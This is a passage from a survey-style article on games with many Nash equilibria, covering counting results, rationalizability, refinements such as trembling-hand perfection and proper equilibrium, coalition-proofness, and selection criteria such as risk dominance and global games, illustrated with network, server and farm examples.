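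At γ = 0, the entropy of equilibria per species grows in proportion to (σ − σ_c)² just above the threshold, so the number of equilibria increases slowly at first. Ros and colleagues also found that the average number is much larger than the typical number. None of the uninvadable equilibria is stable when γ is 0, so abundances never settle. By contrast, the SK game, in which choices are discrete, has only one pure equilibrium on average when reciprocity is zero, however strong the interactions are.

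*Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (Louis-Sarrola and Ros, 2026) extended the count to all values of the reciprocity γ from 0 to 1. Above σ_c, it distinguishes a "fragile" phase, in which every uninvadable equilibrium is unstable, from a "robust" phase, in which exponentially many are stable. The robust phase begins when γ exceeds roughly 0.549 + 0.318/σ, or about 0.71 when σ is 2. If γ is below about 0.55, no value of σ above σ_c produces stable uninvadable equilibria. The calculation assumes that all pairs of typical equilibria with the same diversity are equally similar, which is known to be only an approximation at γ = 1.

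On sparse networks, randomness and network structure can together produce multiple equilibria. *Sparse Interactions Reshape Stability in Random Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (Tarabolo, Dall'Asta and Mulet, 2025) studies random networks in which each species interacts with K others. With equal link strengths, it recovers the threshold of 1/(2√(K − 1)), which is 0.354 for K = 3 and 0.167 for K = 10. When link strengths vary, multiple equilibria appear at a weaker average level of competition. They appear even at γ = −1, where random variations in the two directions of a link are exactly opposed. That degree of opposition rules out multiple equilibria when every species interacts with every other.

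## Why many equilibria undermine prediction

The objection that Altarelli and colleagues and others raise to equilibrium as a prediction has three premises:

- A prediction must rule out some answers to the forecaster's question.
- The equilibria of the game give different answers to that question.
- Neither the definition of equilibrium nor the players' rationality picks out one of them.

If all of these hold, a forecaster who knows only that play will be in equilibrium cannot answer the question.

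A prediction can leave more than one possible outcome and still be useful, as long as it narrows the answers to the question at hand. In the minority game with 101 players, the pure equilibria make up about 16% of all combinations of choices. If we know that play is in one of them, we know almost exactly how many players choose each option, but nothing about what any particular player chooses.

### How little rationality rules out

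Every equilibrium meets the definition equally well, so narrowing them down requires something beyond the definition. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far the players' rationality can narrow the possibilities. They call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on. To find these strategies, one removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief, then repeats this with the remaining strategies until no more can be removed. *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* explains the idea that players should choose only strategies consistent with common knowledge of rationality, which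 means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In the best-shot game, this procedure eliminates no choices if every player has at least one neighbour. A player's best response is to buy if they expect no neighbour to buy, and not to buy if they expect a neighbour to. Either expectation is reasonable, because the neighbours are in the same position. All 2^N combinations of choices are therefore consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Assuming equilibrium is much stronger than assuming rationality, but it still leaves a huge number of outcomes.

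Even when a game has only one equilibrium, rationality does not always imply that players will choose it. In the effort game, it does if best responses are a contraction, because each round of reasoning then narrows the range of efforts that players can expect, until only the equilibrium remains. Bernheim proves a more general result of this kind. But in the earlier example of ten players all linked to each other, with δ = 0.5, every effort from 0 to 1 is rationalizable, even though there is only one equilibrium. A player should choose 1 if they expect the others to do nothing and 0 if they expect the others all to choose 1, and expectations in between justify every effort in between.

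Players may not even want to be in equilibrium. Bernheim describes a two-player game whose only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both instead try to outguess each other using two other rationalizable strategies, and are equally good at it, they get 3.5 each on average.

### What players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, look for assumptions about players' knowledge that would guarantee equilibrium. They first observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. The players do not need to know that the others are rational.

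Aumann and Brandenburger treat a player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. With two players, these beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other is rational. With three or more players, the beliefs must also be common knowledge, and the players need a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

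One of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Two players play matching pennies, while a third can take a certain payoff of 2 or bet that the pennies will match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the pennies match half the time, so the third player takes the 2. Suppose instead that the third player thinks each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the two will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25, and the third player takes it. All three players are rational and their beliefs are common knowledge, but the beliefs do not form an equilibrium.

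These conditions do not help to choose between equilibria, because players could satisfy them at any equilibrium of any game, as Aumann and Brandenburger show. The conditions require players to know each other's choices or beliefs, but do not specify how players get this knowledge. If a game has only one rationalizable outcome, players can work out what the others will do. In the triangles, a player cannot work out from the payoffs whether a neighbour will buy, so the knowledge has to come from another source, such as past behaviour or an agreement. Aumann and Brandenburger call knowledge of what others will do "undoubtedly a strong assumption", although they note that players might also end up in equilibrium by accident. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* describes this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium as unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common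 prior.

Logic alone does not show that repeating the game solves the problem. Bernheim argues that players who know a game will be repeated are playing a new, larger game, and that rational players need not converge on an equilibrium of the original one. Bernheim also argues that a rule that always picked one equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, and would predict behaviour only if people already found that equilibrium salient.

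### Players who expect different equilibria

Suppose that each player in a triangle independently picks one of the three pure equilibria at random and plays their part in it. Each player then buys with probability 1/3. The result is a pure equilibrium if exactly one of them buys, which has a probability of

3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9.

In each triangle, the probability that nobody buys is 8/27 and the probability that more than one player buys is 7/27, which leaves a 4/9 probability of an equilibrium. Although each player is following an equilibrium, the probability that the combined result is one is (4/9)¹⁰, or about 0.0003, for ten triangles and about 6 × 10⁻³⁶ for a hundred.

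The average number of buyers is still one per triangle, and among 300 players the total would usually be between 84 and 116. An equilibrium forecast of 100 buyers would therefore be nearly right. A forecast that everyone has access to the book would be badly wrong, since about 89 players would have neither bought it nor have a neighbour to borrow it from. (If the price is exactly 4/9, buying with probability 1/3 happens to be a mixed equilibrium. At any other price, a player who knew how the others were choosing would do better either to buy for certain or not to buy at all.)

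A mismatch can also overturn a prediction that all the equilibria share. Bernheim describes a player who thinks that one opponent expects one equilibrium and another opponent expects a different one. For example, suppose that B and C must each choose server 1 or server 2, and both want to avoid sharing. A can use whichever of the two is free, or a slower server 3, and has no effect on B or C. In both pure equilibria, B and C occupy servers 1 and 2, so A uses server 3. But suppose A thinks that B expects the equilibrium in which B uses server 1, while C expects the one in which C uses server 1. A then expects server 2 to be free, so A's best response is server 2 rather than server 3.

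### Individuals and totals

In the triangles, each player buys in exactly a third of the pure equilibria, so equilibrium fixes the total but provides no information about who will buy. On a star, even the total varies between equilibria.

A total can be predictable even when the equilibria disagree about it, if the forecaster knows something about how players reach them. Take a random network in which every pair of players has the same probability of a link and the average number of links is m. At first nobody owns the good. Players then consider buying one at a time, in random order, and buy if no neighbour has done so. Let t be the share of players who have already had a turn, and ρ the number of buyers so far divided by the total number of players. The next player has no link to any buyer with probability e^(−mρ), so

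dρ/dt = e^(−mρ), which gives ρ = ln(1 + mt)/m.

When everyone has had a turn, t is 1 and the share of buyers is ln(1 + m)/m, which is 0.462 for m = 3. In a network of 10,000 players, about 4,621 then buy, with a standard deviation of about 31, even though an enormous number of groups of buyers are possible.

The starting share of buyers hardly affects the final share in this game. Dall'Asta and colleagues simulated best responses from different starting shares and found almost the same final share each time. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) reaches the same conclusion with a mean-field approximation, which treats neighbours' choices as independent. The final share then solves ρ = e^(−mρ), whatever the starting share. For m = 3 the solution is 0.350, about a quarter below the exact value for the process above, so the approximation is more useful for showing that the final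 share is predictable than for estimating it.

Individual behaviour is also partly predictable. The same paper finds that players with many links buy less often, because they are more likely to have a neighbour who buys. In the process above with m = 3, a player with one link buys with probability 0.72 and a player with six links with probability 0.21. These probabilities come from the order in which players move, not from the equilibrium condition.

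Totals are harder to predict when players want to do what their neighbours do. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) studies a game in which players differ in how many active neighbours they need before they want to be active too. On random networks with four links per player, it finds equilibria across an interval of activity levels. The total depends on the starting point. If everyone starts active and players drop out when they want to, they stop at the equilibrium with the most activity, whereas starting with everyone inactive leads to the one with the least.

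### When multiplicity is harmless

Some games have infinitely many equilibria whose differences don't matter to anyone. Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025), in *Interconnected Contests*, study two players who divide their effort among several battlefields, such as advertising channels or constituencies. Effort on one battlefield can spill over to others. In one example, three battlefields are worth 1 each, effort costs 1 per unit, and a player's chance of winning a battlefield is their share of the total effective effort there. Each unit of effort player 1 puts into battlefield 1 also adds half a unit on battlefield 2 and three units on battlefield 3, while each unit put into battlefield 3 also adds two units on battlefield 1. Player 2's effort has no spillovers.

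In equilibrium, player 1 can spend any amount from about 0.31 to 0.44 on battlefield 1 and adjust the other two amounts to match. The paper gives a wider range, but outside these limits player 2 would gain by contesting battlefield 3. In all these equilibria, each player spends 17/36 in total, player 1 wins the three battlefields with probabilities 2/3, 1/2 and 1, and the payoffs are 61/36 and 13/36. A forecaster could therefore predict total spending and each player's chance of winning each battlefield without knowing which equilibrium is played.

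Dziubiński and colleagues show that the players in their model don't need to coordinate on one equilibrium, because the equilibria are interchangeable. If the two players follow different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Equal payoffs alone do not guarantee this. When thirty users share three identical wireless access points, everybody gets the same speed in every pure equilibrium. But if each user independently picks one of these equilibria at random and follows it, the probability of an even split is only 2.7%. Otherwise, some users have slower connections than others.

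### The typical equilibrium as a forecast

If almost all equilibria have nearly the same total or payoff, as in the large random games of *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, a forecaster could predict that value. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas from the most numerous arrangements of its molecules.

Weighting equilibria equally can mislead because players do not draw an equilibrium at random. A star with a centre and nine outer players has two pure equilibria, so equal weights give a probability of 1/2 that the centre buys. Suppose we replace each outer player with a household of two people who are linked to each other and to the centre. The centre still buys in only one equilibrium, but there are now 2⁹ = 512 in which it does not, because either member of each household can be the buyer. The probability that the centre buys drops to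 1/513, even though the change gives the centre no reason to stop buying if it already does.

The way players adjust can also favour exponentially rare equilibria. In the service-provision game, users from random starts did far better than in the typical equilibrium. The same happens on a smaller scale in the best-shot game. On a random network of 1,000 players with three links each, the most numerous equilibria have about 352 buyers, but if players consider buying one at a time in random order, about 375 buy. According to the cavity equations, equilibria with 352 buyers outnumber those with 375 by roughly 100,000 to one. The typical equilibrium is still a reasonable forecast here, because its number of buyers is only 6% too low. Whether it is reasonable in another game depends on how players adjust, which cannot be learned by counting equilibria.

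### Predicting the effect of a change

Economists often predict a policy's effect by comparing the equilibrium before it with the one after it, a method called comparative statics. When a game has several equilibria, the forecaster has to know which one the players start from and which one they will move to.

Suppose two separate stars have 9 and 99 outer players, and only the two centres buy. A new link then connects the centres. Each centre could now borrow from the other, so one stops buying, and the outer players who relied on it have to buy for themselves. The number of buyers rises from 2 to 10 if the small star's centre stops, or to 100 if the large star's centre does. Both results are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on who reacts first.

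A forecaster who did not know the starting point could not even tell whether the new link would raise or lower the number of purchases, because there are equilibria with 2, 10, 100 and 108 buyers before the change and with 10, 100 and 108 after it. Economists who try to infer payoffs from observed behaviour face a related problem, because the same payoffs are compatible with several outcomes.

The effect of a small change in payoffs is easier to predict if the starting equilibrium is known and strict, because it remains an equilibrium and players who move only when they can gain will stay where they are. This helps less in a large disordered game such as the SK game, where slight changes in the interactions can lead learning players to a very different outcome.

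Reversing a policy may not reverse its effect. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, objects that comparative statics ignores both the path between equilibria and the history that led to the current one, and illustrates this with a restaurant that people like better when it is busy. Suppose the most that potential customers would pay to eat in an empty restaurant is spread evenly between 10 and 14, and each would pay 6 more if it were full. At a price of 15, an empty restaurant stays empty because nobody would pay more than 14, while a full one stays full because even the least keen customer would pay 16. Both outcomes are stable equilibria at any price between 14 and 16.

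If the restaurant is full at a price of 13 and the owner raises the price to 15, it stays full. If the owner then raises it to 17, customers leave until the restaurant is empty, and they don't come back at 15, only when the price drops below 14. A forecaster who knew everyone's preferences and the current price of 15 would still need to know the restaurant's past prices to predict whether anyone was eating there.

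## Refinements of Nash equilibrium

One way to deal with multiple equilibria is to apply a refinement, an added condition that rules out some Nash equilibria as unreasonable or unstable. Van Damme describes refinements as conditions an equilibrium must meet to be truly self-enforcing. The best-known refinements remove few equilibria from the games discussed so far, because they target equilibria in which some player is indifferent between strategies.

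### An implausible equilibrium

Suppose two farms share an irrigation channel with two gates, and each farm controls one. If both gates are open, each farm gets water and a payoff of 1. Otherwise, neither gets water and both payoffs are 0. Both farms opening their gates is an equilibrium, but so is both keeping them shut, because a farm that opens its gate alone still gets no water. The second equilibrium is implausible, since opening a gate cannot hurt a farm and might help it.

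Similar equilibria arise when players move in turn. Suppose the downstream farm threatens to wreck the channel if the upstream farm takes any water, even though the downstream farm would suffer badly from doing so. If the upstream farm takes none, neither farm can gain by changing its plan alone, because the downstream farm never has to act on its threat. Van Damme calls such threats incredible, because a rational player would not carry them out. Such examples prompted the search for refinements.

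### Allowing for mistakes

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, requires an equilibrium to make sense even if players occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of mixed-strategy profiles in which every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in every profile of the sequence. The equilibrium with both gates shut fails this test because, if the other farm opens its gate by mistake with any probability q > 0, opening yields an expected payoff of q and shutting yields 0.

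Selten's condition only requires that some pattern of mistakes supports the equilibrium, and that pattern may be implausible. Roger Myerson devised a game that illustrates this problem, which Dán (2025) uses as an exercise in *Computational Game Theory*. In the farm version, each farm can also wreck the channel. If one does, both lose 9 if the other farm's gate is open and 7 if it is not.

| | B: open | B: shut | B: wreck |
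|---|---|---|---|
| **A: open** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **A: shut** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **A: wreck** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Wrecking the channel is never better than shutting the gate, but adding this option makes shutting both gates a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If the other farm opens by mistake with probability q and wrecks the channel by mistake with probability r, a farm gets q − 9r from opening and −7r from shutting. Shutting is better whenever q is less than 2r, for example when the two mistakes are equally likely.

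*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) therefore requires more harmful mistakes to be much rarer than less harmful ones. Mixed strategies are ε-proper if every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability, and uses a worse strategy at most ε times as often as a better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. If the other farm nearly always shuts its gate, wrecking the channel lowers a farm's payoff by about 7 and opening the gate barely lowers it, so r must be far smaller than q. Opening is then better than shutting, so the equilibrium with both gates shut is not proper. Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but this example shows that the reverse does not hold.

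In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a test that covers every pattern of small mistakes. In some games no single equilibrium passes, so the test applies to sets of equilibria. A closed set of equilibria is strategically stable if the game has an equilibrium close to the set whatever small mistakes the players are bound to make, and if no smaller closed set inside it has the same property. The equilibrium with both gates shut is not stable on its own, because the game with mistakes has no equilibrium near it when q is greater than 2r.

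### Why strict equilibria survive

Let g be the smallest amount that any player would lose by deviating alone from a strict equilibrium of a finite game, and let D be the largest difference between any two payoffs of the same player. Suppose there are n players and each makes a mistake with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one of a player's n − 1 opponents makes a mistake is then at most (n − 1)ε. A deviation costs the player at least g if no opponent makes a mistake, and gains at most D if one does. The expected gain from deviating is therefore at most

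(n − 1)εD − [1 − (n − 1)ε]g,

which is negative if ε is below g/[(n − 1)(g + D)]. The equilibrium strategy remains the only best response, whatever the mistakes are. A strict equilibrium is therefore trembling-hand perfect, and it is strategically stable on its own. It is also proper, because the argument still works when costly mistakes are rarer.

Every pure equilibrium of the best-shot game is strict, so these refinements remove none of the 3^(N/3) pure equilibria in a network of separate triangles. The equilibria are also robust to mistakes. If the good costs 0.5, the buyer in a triangle should still buy as long as each neighbour buys by mistake with probability below 0.29. This limit does not depend on the network's size, because only neighbours' mistakes matter.

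The tests do not remove the mixed equilibria of the triangles either. Each triangle has one mixed equilibrium in which all three players randomise, and three in which one player never buys and the other two randomise. All seven equilibria of a triangle, pure and mixed, pass the tests, so 7^(N/3) equilibria of the full network remain.

Refinements are just as weak in most games with random payoffs. Van Damme presents a theorem by John Harsanyi that almost all finite games with simultaneous moves have only regular equilibria. These equilibria shift only slightly when payoffs change slightly, and they pass all three tests. The theorem is less useful for games in which players move in turn, because these have built-in ties. For example, a farm that never has to carry out its threat gets the same payoff whether or not it would have.

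The pure equilibria of the minority game are not strict, because some players would get the same payoff by switching, but they are all trembling-hand perfect. If players on the crowded side switch by mistake slightly more often than those on the other side, every player does best by staying.

### Capacity limits

Before these tests apply, the service-provision game needs another rule to cover mistakes that send too many users to the same unit. Suppose an overfilled unit serves nobody. A pure equilibrium is then strict if every user gets service of positive value and no user can reach another unit that has room and is worth at least as much to them.

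In the earlier example with three users and two units, only the better equilibrium is strict, because in the worse one user 2 gets nothing from unit b and would also get nothing by overfilling unit a. Trembling-hand perfection removes the worse equilibrium, since user 2 should choose a in case user 1 leaves it by mistake. But if b were worth even 0.1 to user 2, the worse equilibrium would be strict and pass every test.

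In the games with 1,000 users, strictness does not favour good equilibria. When users prefer the units where their load is smallest (c = −1), equilibria with poor service leave no unit with enough room for another user, so they are strict if everyone has service. In the optimal equilibria, about half the capacity is free and many users are indifferent between two favourite units with room, so these equilibria are not strict. Equilibria that leave some users without service fail trembling-hand perfection, because those users should try a full unit in case somebody leaves it by mistake. Even a small penalty for being turned away could reverse this last result.

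### Stability in the public-goods game

Refinements can remove far more equilibria when players choose how much to contribute. In Bramoullé and Kranton's public-goods game, a player's only best response is to contribute just enough to bring their own and their neighbours' total to 1, or nothing if the neighbours already contribute that much. Every equilibrium is therefore strict, but the proof above fails because a tiny deviation causes only a tiny loss, so there is no smallest loss g. Selten's treatment does not cover this game because, as *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* points out, it is valid only for finite games.

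Bramoullé and Kranton use a different test, in which everyone's contributions change slightly and all players then repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time. An equilibrium is stable if contributions always return to it after a small enough change. The only stable equilibria are those in which the contributors form a maximal independent set and every non-contributor has at least two contributing neighbours. In *Multiple Public Goods in Networks*, Kundu and Pandey (2021) set out the proof and extend the result to several goods.

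A triangle shows why one contributing neighbour is not enough for stability. Suppose player 1 contributes 1 and the others nothing, and player 2 then raises its contribution to 0.01. Player 1 responds by cutting back to 0.99, while player 2 returns to zero. Players 2 and 3 now both see a shortfall of 0.01, and both fill it. Player 1 then cuts back to 0.98, and the shortfall keeps doubling. After 15 rounds, nobody contributes. In the next round everybody contributes 1, and the players alternate between these extremes forever. The triangle's other equilibria divide a total contribution of 1 differently, but none is stable, so a network of separate triangles has no stable equilibrium.

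A ring of four players has two stable equilibria, in each of which one opposite pair contributes and the other does not. Each non-contributor has access to 2 units, so it still has no need to contribute if one neighbour cuts back slightly, and contributions return to the equilibrium within two rounds. In the ring's only other equilibrium, which is unstable, everyone contributes 1/3. In a network of n/4 separate four-player rings, 2^(n/4) of the 3^(n/4) equilibria are therefore stable. With 300 players, this is about 4 × 10²² out of 6 × 10³⁵. If another player links to one member of each ring, all but 75 of the 2⁷⁵ stable combinations remain stable, so a connected network can also have exponentially many stable equilibria.

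The test is much more selective in one large ring. Every non-contributor needs a contributor on both sides, so contributors and non-contributors must alternate. A ring of 30 players has 4,610 equilibria in which players contribute either 1 or nothing, but only two are stable. A ring of 31 has no stable ones. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, report that in exploratory simulations, a large proportion of equilibria were typically unstable, but they say little is known about how this proportion depends on the network.

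The result for triangles depends on a neighbour's contribution being a perfect substitute for one's own. Let δ again be the amount by which a player cuts back for each unit that a neighbour contributes. Bramoullé and colleagues analyse stability when players adjust gradually. If every non-contributor would stay inactive after a small change, an equilibrium is stable exactly when δ|λ_min| is below 1, where λ_min is now the lowest eigenvalue of the network restricted to contributors. If the contributors form an independent set, this eigenvalue is 0, so the condition holds. A triangle therefore has three stable equilibria when δ is even slightly above 1, and N players in separate triangles have 3^(N/3). When δ is below 1, a triangle has only one equilibrium, which is stable.

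Stability also returns if players benefit from the largest contribution nearby instead of the total. A non-contributor whose neighbour cuts back from 1 to 0.99 would have to contribute a full unit to gain 0.01. Ghosh and Kundu find that this change reduces the number of Nash equilibria but increases the number of stable ones.

### Connected sets of equilibria

Bervoets and Faure object to testing equilibria one at a time when the equilibria form a continuum. In a triangle, any small transfer of effort from one contributor to another leads to a different equilibrium, so players have no reason to return to the original one. Bervoets and Faure instead test whole connected sets of equilibria. A set is an attractor if players who start near it and gradually adjust towards their best responses always approach it.

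With perfect substitutes, every attractor contains at least one equilibrium in which all contributions are 1 or 0, and we need to check only these equilibria to test a connected set. The set is an attractor if, in each one it contains, each contributor and the non-contributors who have that contributor as their only contributing neighbour are all neighbours of each other.

The set of all equilibria of a triangle passes this test. Even the example above requires everyone to respond at once. If player 1 responds first, the total contribution returns to 1 and nobody wants to change anything. A network of separate triangles has a single attractor, which includes all 3^(N/3) equilibria with one full contributor per triangle, so only the total in each triangle is predictable. In a ring of 31 players, the only attractor includes 31 equilibria with 15 full contributors each, so the number of contributors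 in such equilibria is also predictable.

Bervoets and Faure prove that every network has at least one attractor, because any connected set of equilibria that contains a largest possible independent set of contributors is one. They also count the attractors in all 11.7 million connected networks of ten players. About 68% have one attractor, 29% have two, and none has more than six. Some larger networks have many more. When n players are arranged in separate four-player rings, each of the 2^(n/4) stable equilibria is an attractor by itself.

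### Deviations by groups

Players who cannot gain by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium may still gain by deviating as a group. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one from which no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits every member.

This demanding condition removes no pure equilibria from the best-shot game. Borrowers already get the highest possible payoff, so a group whose members all gain must consist entirely of buyers. Each of them would have to stop buying and borrow from a neighbour who still buys, which is impossible because no two buyers are neighbours. All 3^(N/3) pure equilibria of the triangles are therefore strong. So are the roughly 5.6 × 10¹² equilibria in which thirty users split evenly between three wireless access points. A group could gain only if all its members ended up at access points with fewer than ten users. But if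 one point fell below ten users, another would rise above ten, and the group members who moved there would be worse off.

The condition is more useful in the service-provision game. In the worst equilibrium found at c = −1, 800 users are at units they value at only 1. Two users at different units can both gain by swapping if each can reach the other's unit and values it more. Given the probabilities used to generate the game, about 3% of pairs should be able to gain this way, so the equilibrium is almost certainly not strong. In the optimal equilibria, every user has a favourite unit, so no group can gain and roughly 10²⁹⁵ equilibria remain.

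In other games, no equilibrium is strong. One example is the effort game with two linked players, the simple payoffs given earlier and δ = 0.5. In its only equilibrium, both players choose an effort of 2/3 and get about 0.22 each. If both reduced their effort to 1/2, they would get 0.25 each. However, each would then want to raise their effort to 0.75 while the other stayed at 1/2, so the agreement would not last.

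In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced coalition-proof equilibrium, which does not take such agreements into account. It rules out an equilibrium only if some group can gain by a self-enforcing deviation, meaning one from which no smaller group within that group would gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. The equilibrium of the effort game is therefore coalition-proof. Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof, so coalition-proofness leaves at least as many equilibria in the best-shot and service-provision games as strong equilibrium does.

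A game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, each name one partner to share equipment with, and two of them share only if they name each other. A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Sharing is worth 2 with the preferred partner and 1 with the other, and not sharing is worth 0. If A and B share, B and C can both gain by naming each other instead, and neither would then want to back out alone. Each of the other two pairs likewise loses a member to the laboratory left out. The mixed equilibria fail in a similar way, because some pair can always gain by agreeing to share.

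## Criteria for selecting one equilibrium

A selection criterion is a rule meant to pick one equilibrium from those that remain after refinement. Unlike a refinement, it can reject an equilibrium without identifying a flaw in it. The best-known criteria work well when players want to choose the same action, but much less well when they compete for scarce resources.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

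Suppose two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, compare such equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, as the stag equilibrium does here. Risk dominance depends on what players would lose by deviating. Let u_A and u_B be the losses of A and B if they deviate alone from one strict equilibrium, and v_A and v_B their losses from the other. In a game with two players and two actions, the first equilibrium risk-dominates the second if

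u_A × u_B > v_A × v_B.

A hunter loses 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 9, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is better only if a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with a probability above 3/4, and a hunter with no idea what the other will do is better off hunting hare. When risk dominance and payoff dominance disagree, Harsanyi and Selten's theory follows payoff dominance.

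Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the first server game, where two users choose between a fast and a slow server. Each user prefers the equilibrium in which they have the fast server, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. In both equilibria, one user would lose 3 by deviating and the other would lose 1, so the products of these losses are equal and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

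### Paths from a simpler game

For more complicated games, Harsanyi and Selten use a tracing procedure. It starts from prior probabilities of what each player will do. Each player's payoff is a weighted average of the payoff from playing against the priors, with weight 1 − t, and the payoff from playing against the others' actual strategies, with weight t. At t = 0, each player chooses a best response to the priors. At t = 1, they are playing the original game. The procedure follows a path of equilibria from t = 0 to t = 1 and selects the equilibrium it reaches there. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes that t may have to decrease as well as increase along the path.

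In the stag hunt, the prior assumes that each hunter considers every probability of the other hunting stag equally likely. Hunting stag is the better choice only if that probability is above 3/4, so the prior probability of stag is 1/4. Against this prior, stag yields 1 and hare yields 3. Both hunters therefore start with hare, which remains the best choice until t = 1.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different path in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In the logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to

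e^(λ × expected payoff of the action),

where the expected payoff takes the other players' mistakes into account. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows they come ever closer to best responses. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game a single path leads from random choice to one Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the probability of hunting stag is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.28 at λ = 0.5 and 0.06 at λ = 1, so this path also leads to the hare.

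The logit path depends on how the analyst lists the actions, even when the hunters' real options stay the same. Suppose there are four equally good weapons for hunting stag, and the analyst counts each as a separate action. Random choice then gives stag a probability of 4/5, which is above 3/4, and the path leads to the stag equilibrium.

### Potential maximisation

In a potential game, another criterion is to choose the equilibrium with the highest potential. With two players and two actions, this selects the same equilibrium as risk dominance. A's deviation from either equilibrium leads to the same outcome as B's deviation from the other, so the same two outcomes can follow a deviation from either equilibrium. The potential falls further to each of these outcomes from the equilibrium with the higher potential. Since a player's loss from deviating equals the fall in potential, both losses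 are larger at that equilibrium, and so is their product.

The criterion can be very selective when players want to coordinate. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, an active player gets 1 for each active neighbour, and an inactive player gets a fixed θ for each neighbour. If θ is the same for everyone, the potential is

(1 − 2θ) × (links between active players) − θ × (links between active and inactive players).

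The potential is highest when everybody is active if θ is below 1/2, and when nobody is active if θ is above 1/2. In both cases, selecting the equilibrium with the highest potential leaves only one on any network where everyone has a neighbour, even if the game has exponentially many equilibria.

Everyone being active is also payoff-dominant for every θ below 1, so the criteria conflict when θ is between 1/2 and 1. The same paper reports simulations of best responses at θ = 0.55 on networks of 10,000 players. Activity died out if few players were active at the start, but could persist at a high level if at least half were. Neither criterion could have predicted the outcome without the starting point.

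The main theoretical support for potential maximisation comes from robustness to incomplete information, a test that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris introduced in 1997. Suppose players' payoffs are almost certainly those of the original game, but players have private information about whether they differ. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every such game has an equilibrium in which players nearly always behave as they do in the original one. The test is demanding because a small doubt about one player's payoffs can spread through players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Takashi Ui proved in 2001 that a unique potential-maximising outcome is robust as long as players with different payoffs have a dominant action. Morris and Ui extended the result in 2005 to more general kinds of potential and to sets of equilibria. Some kinds of noisy learning also lead to potential maximisers.

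These results need a function that measures the size of players' gains, as Rosenthal's does. In Etesami's storage game, the total weight between groups rises whenever a server lowers its own cost, but it doesn't measure the size of the saving. Raising the function's value at any strict equilibrium would preserve this property, so functions of this kind can rank strict equilibria in any order. The best-shot game has an exact potential in a triangle, but not in a row of three players. In the row, the middle player's purchase always removes an end player's reason to buy, but an end player's purchase makes no difference to the middle player if the other end player has already bought.

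In the service-provision game, the potential is total utility, so the criterion selects the optimal equilibria. About 10²⁹⁵ of these remain when users prefer the units where their load is smallest, and the simulated users usually ended up far from them after a bad start. In the SK game with full reciprocity, the criterion selects the best arrangement, which players who learn from experience do not reach.

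### Global games

Players' uncertainty about the payoffs can also select an equilibrium. In a global game, each player observes the payoffs only through a private, slightly noisy signal. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the original example, in which two players decide whether to invest. Not investing yields 0. Investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. If both players know θ, each does better to invest when θ is above 1 and not to invest when θ is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria.

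Now suppose that all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and that each player observes θ with an independent, normally distributed error. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average, and thinks the other player's signal is as likely to be above x as below it. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the players can reason as follows:

1. A player with a signal below 0 does not invest, because investing would lose money on average even if the other player invested.
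2. A player with a signal of 0 therefore thinks that the other will stay out with a probability of at least 1/2. Investing would pay −1/2 at best. The same reasoning rules out investing for every signal up to 0.148.
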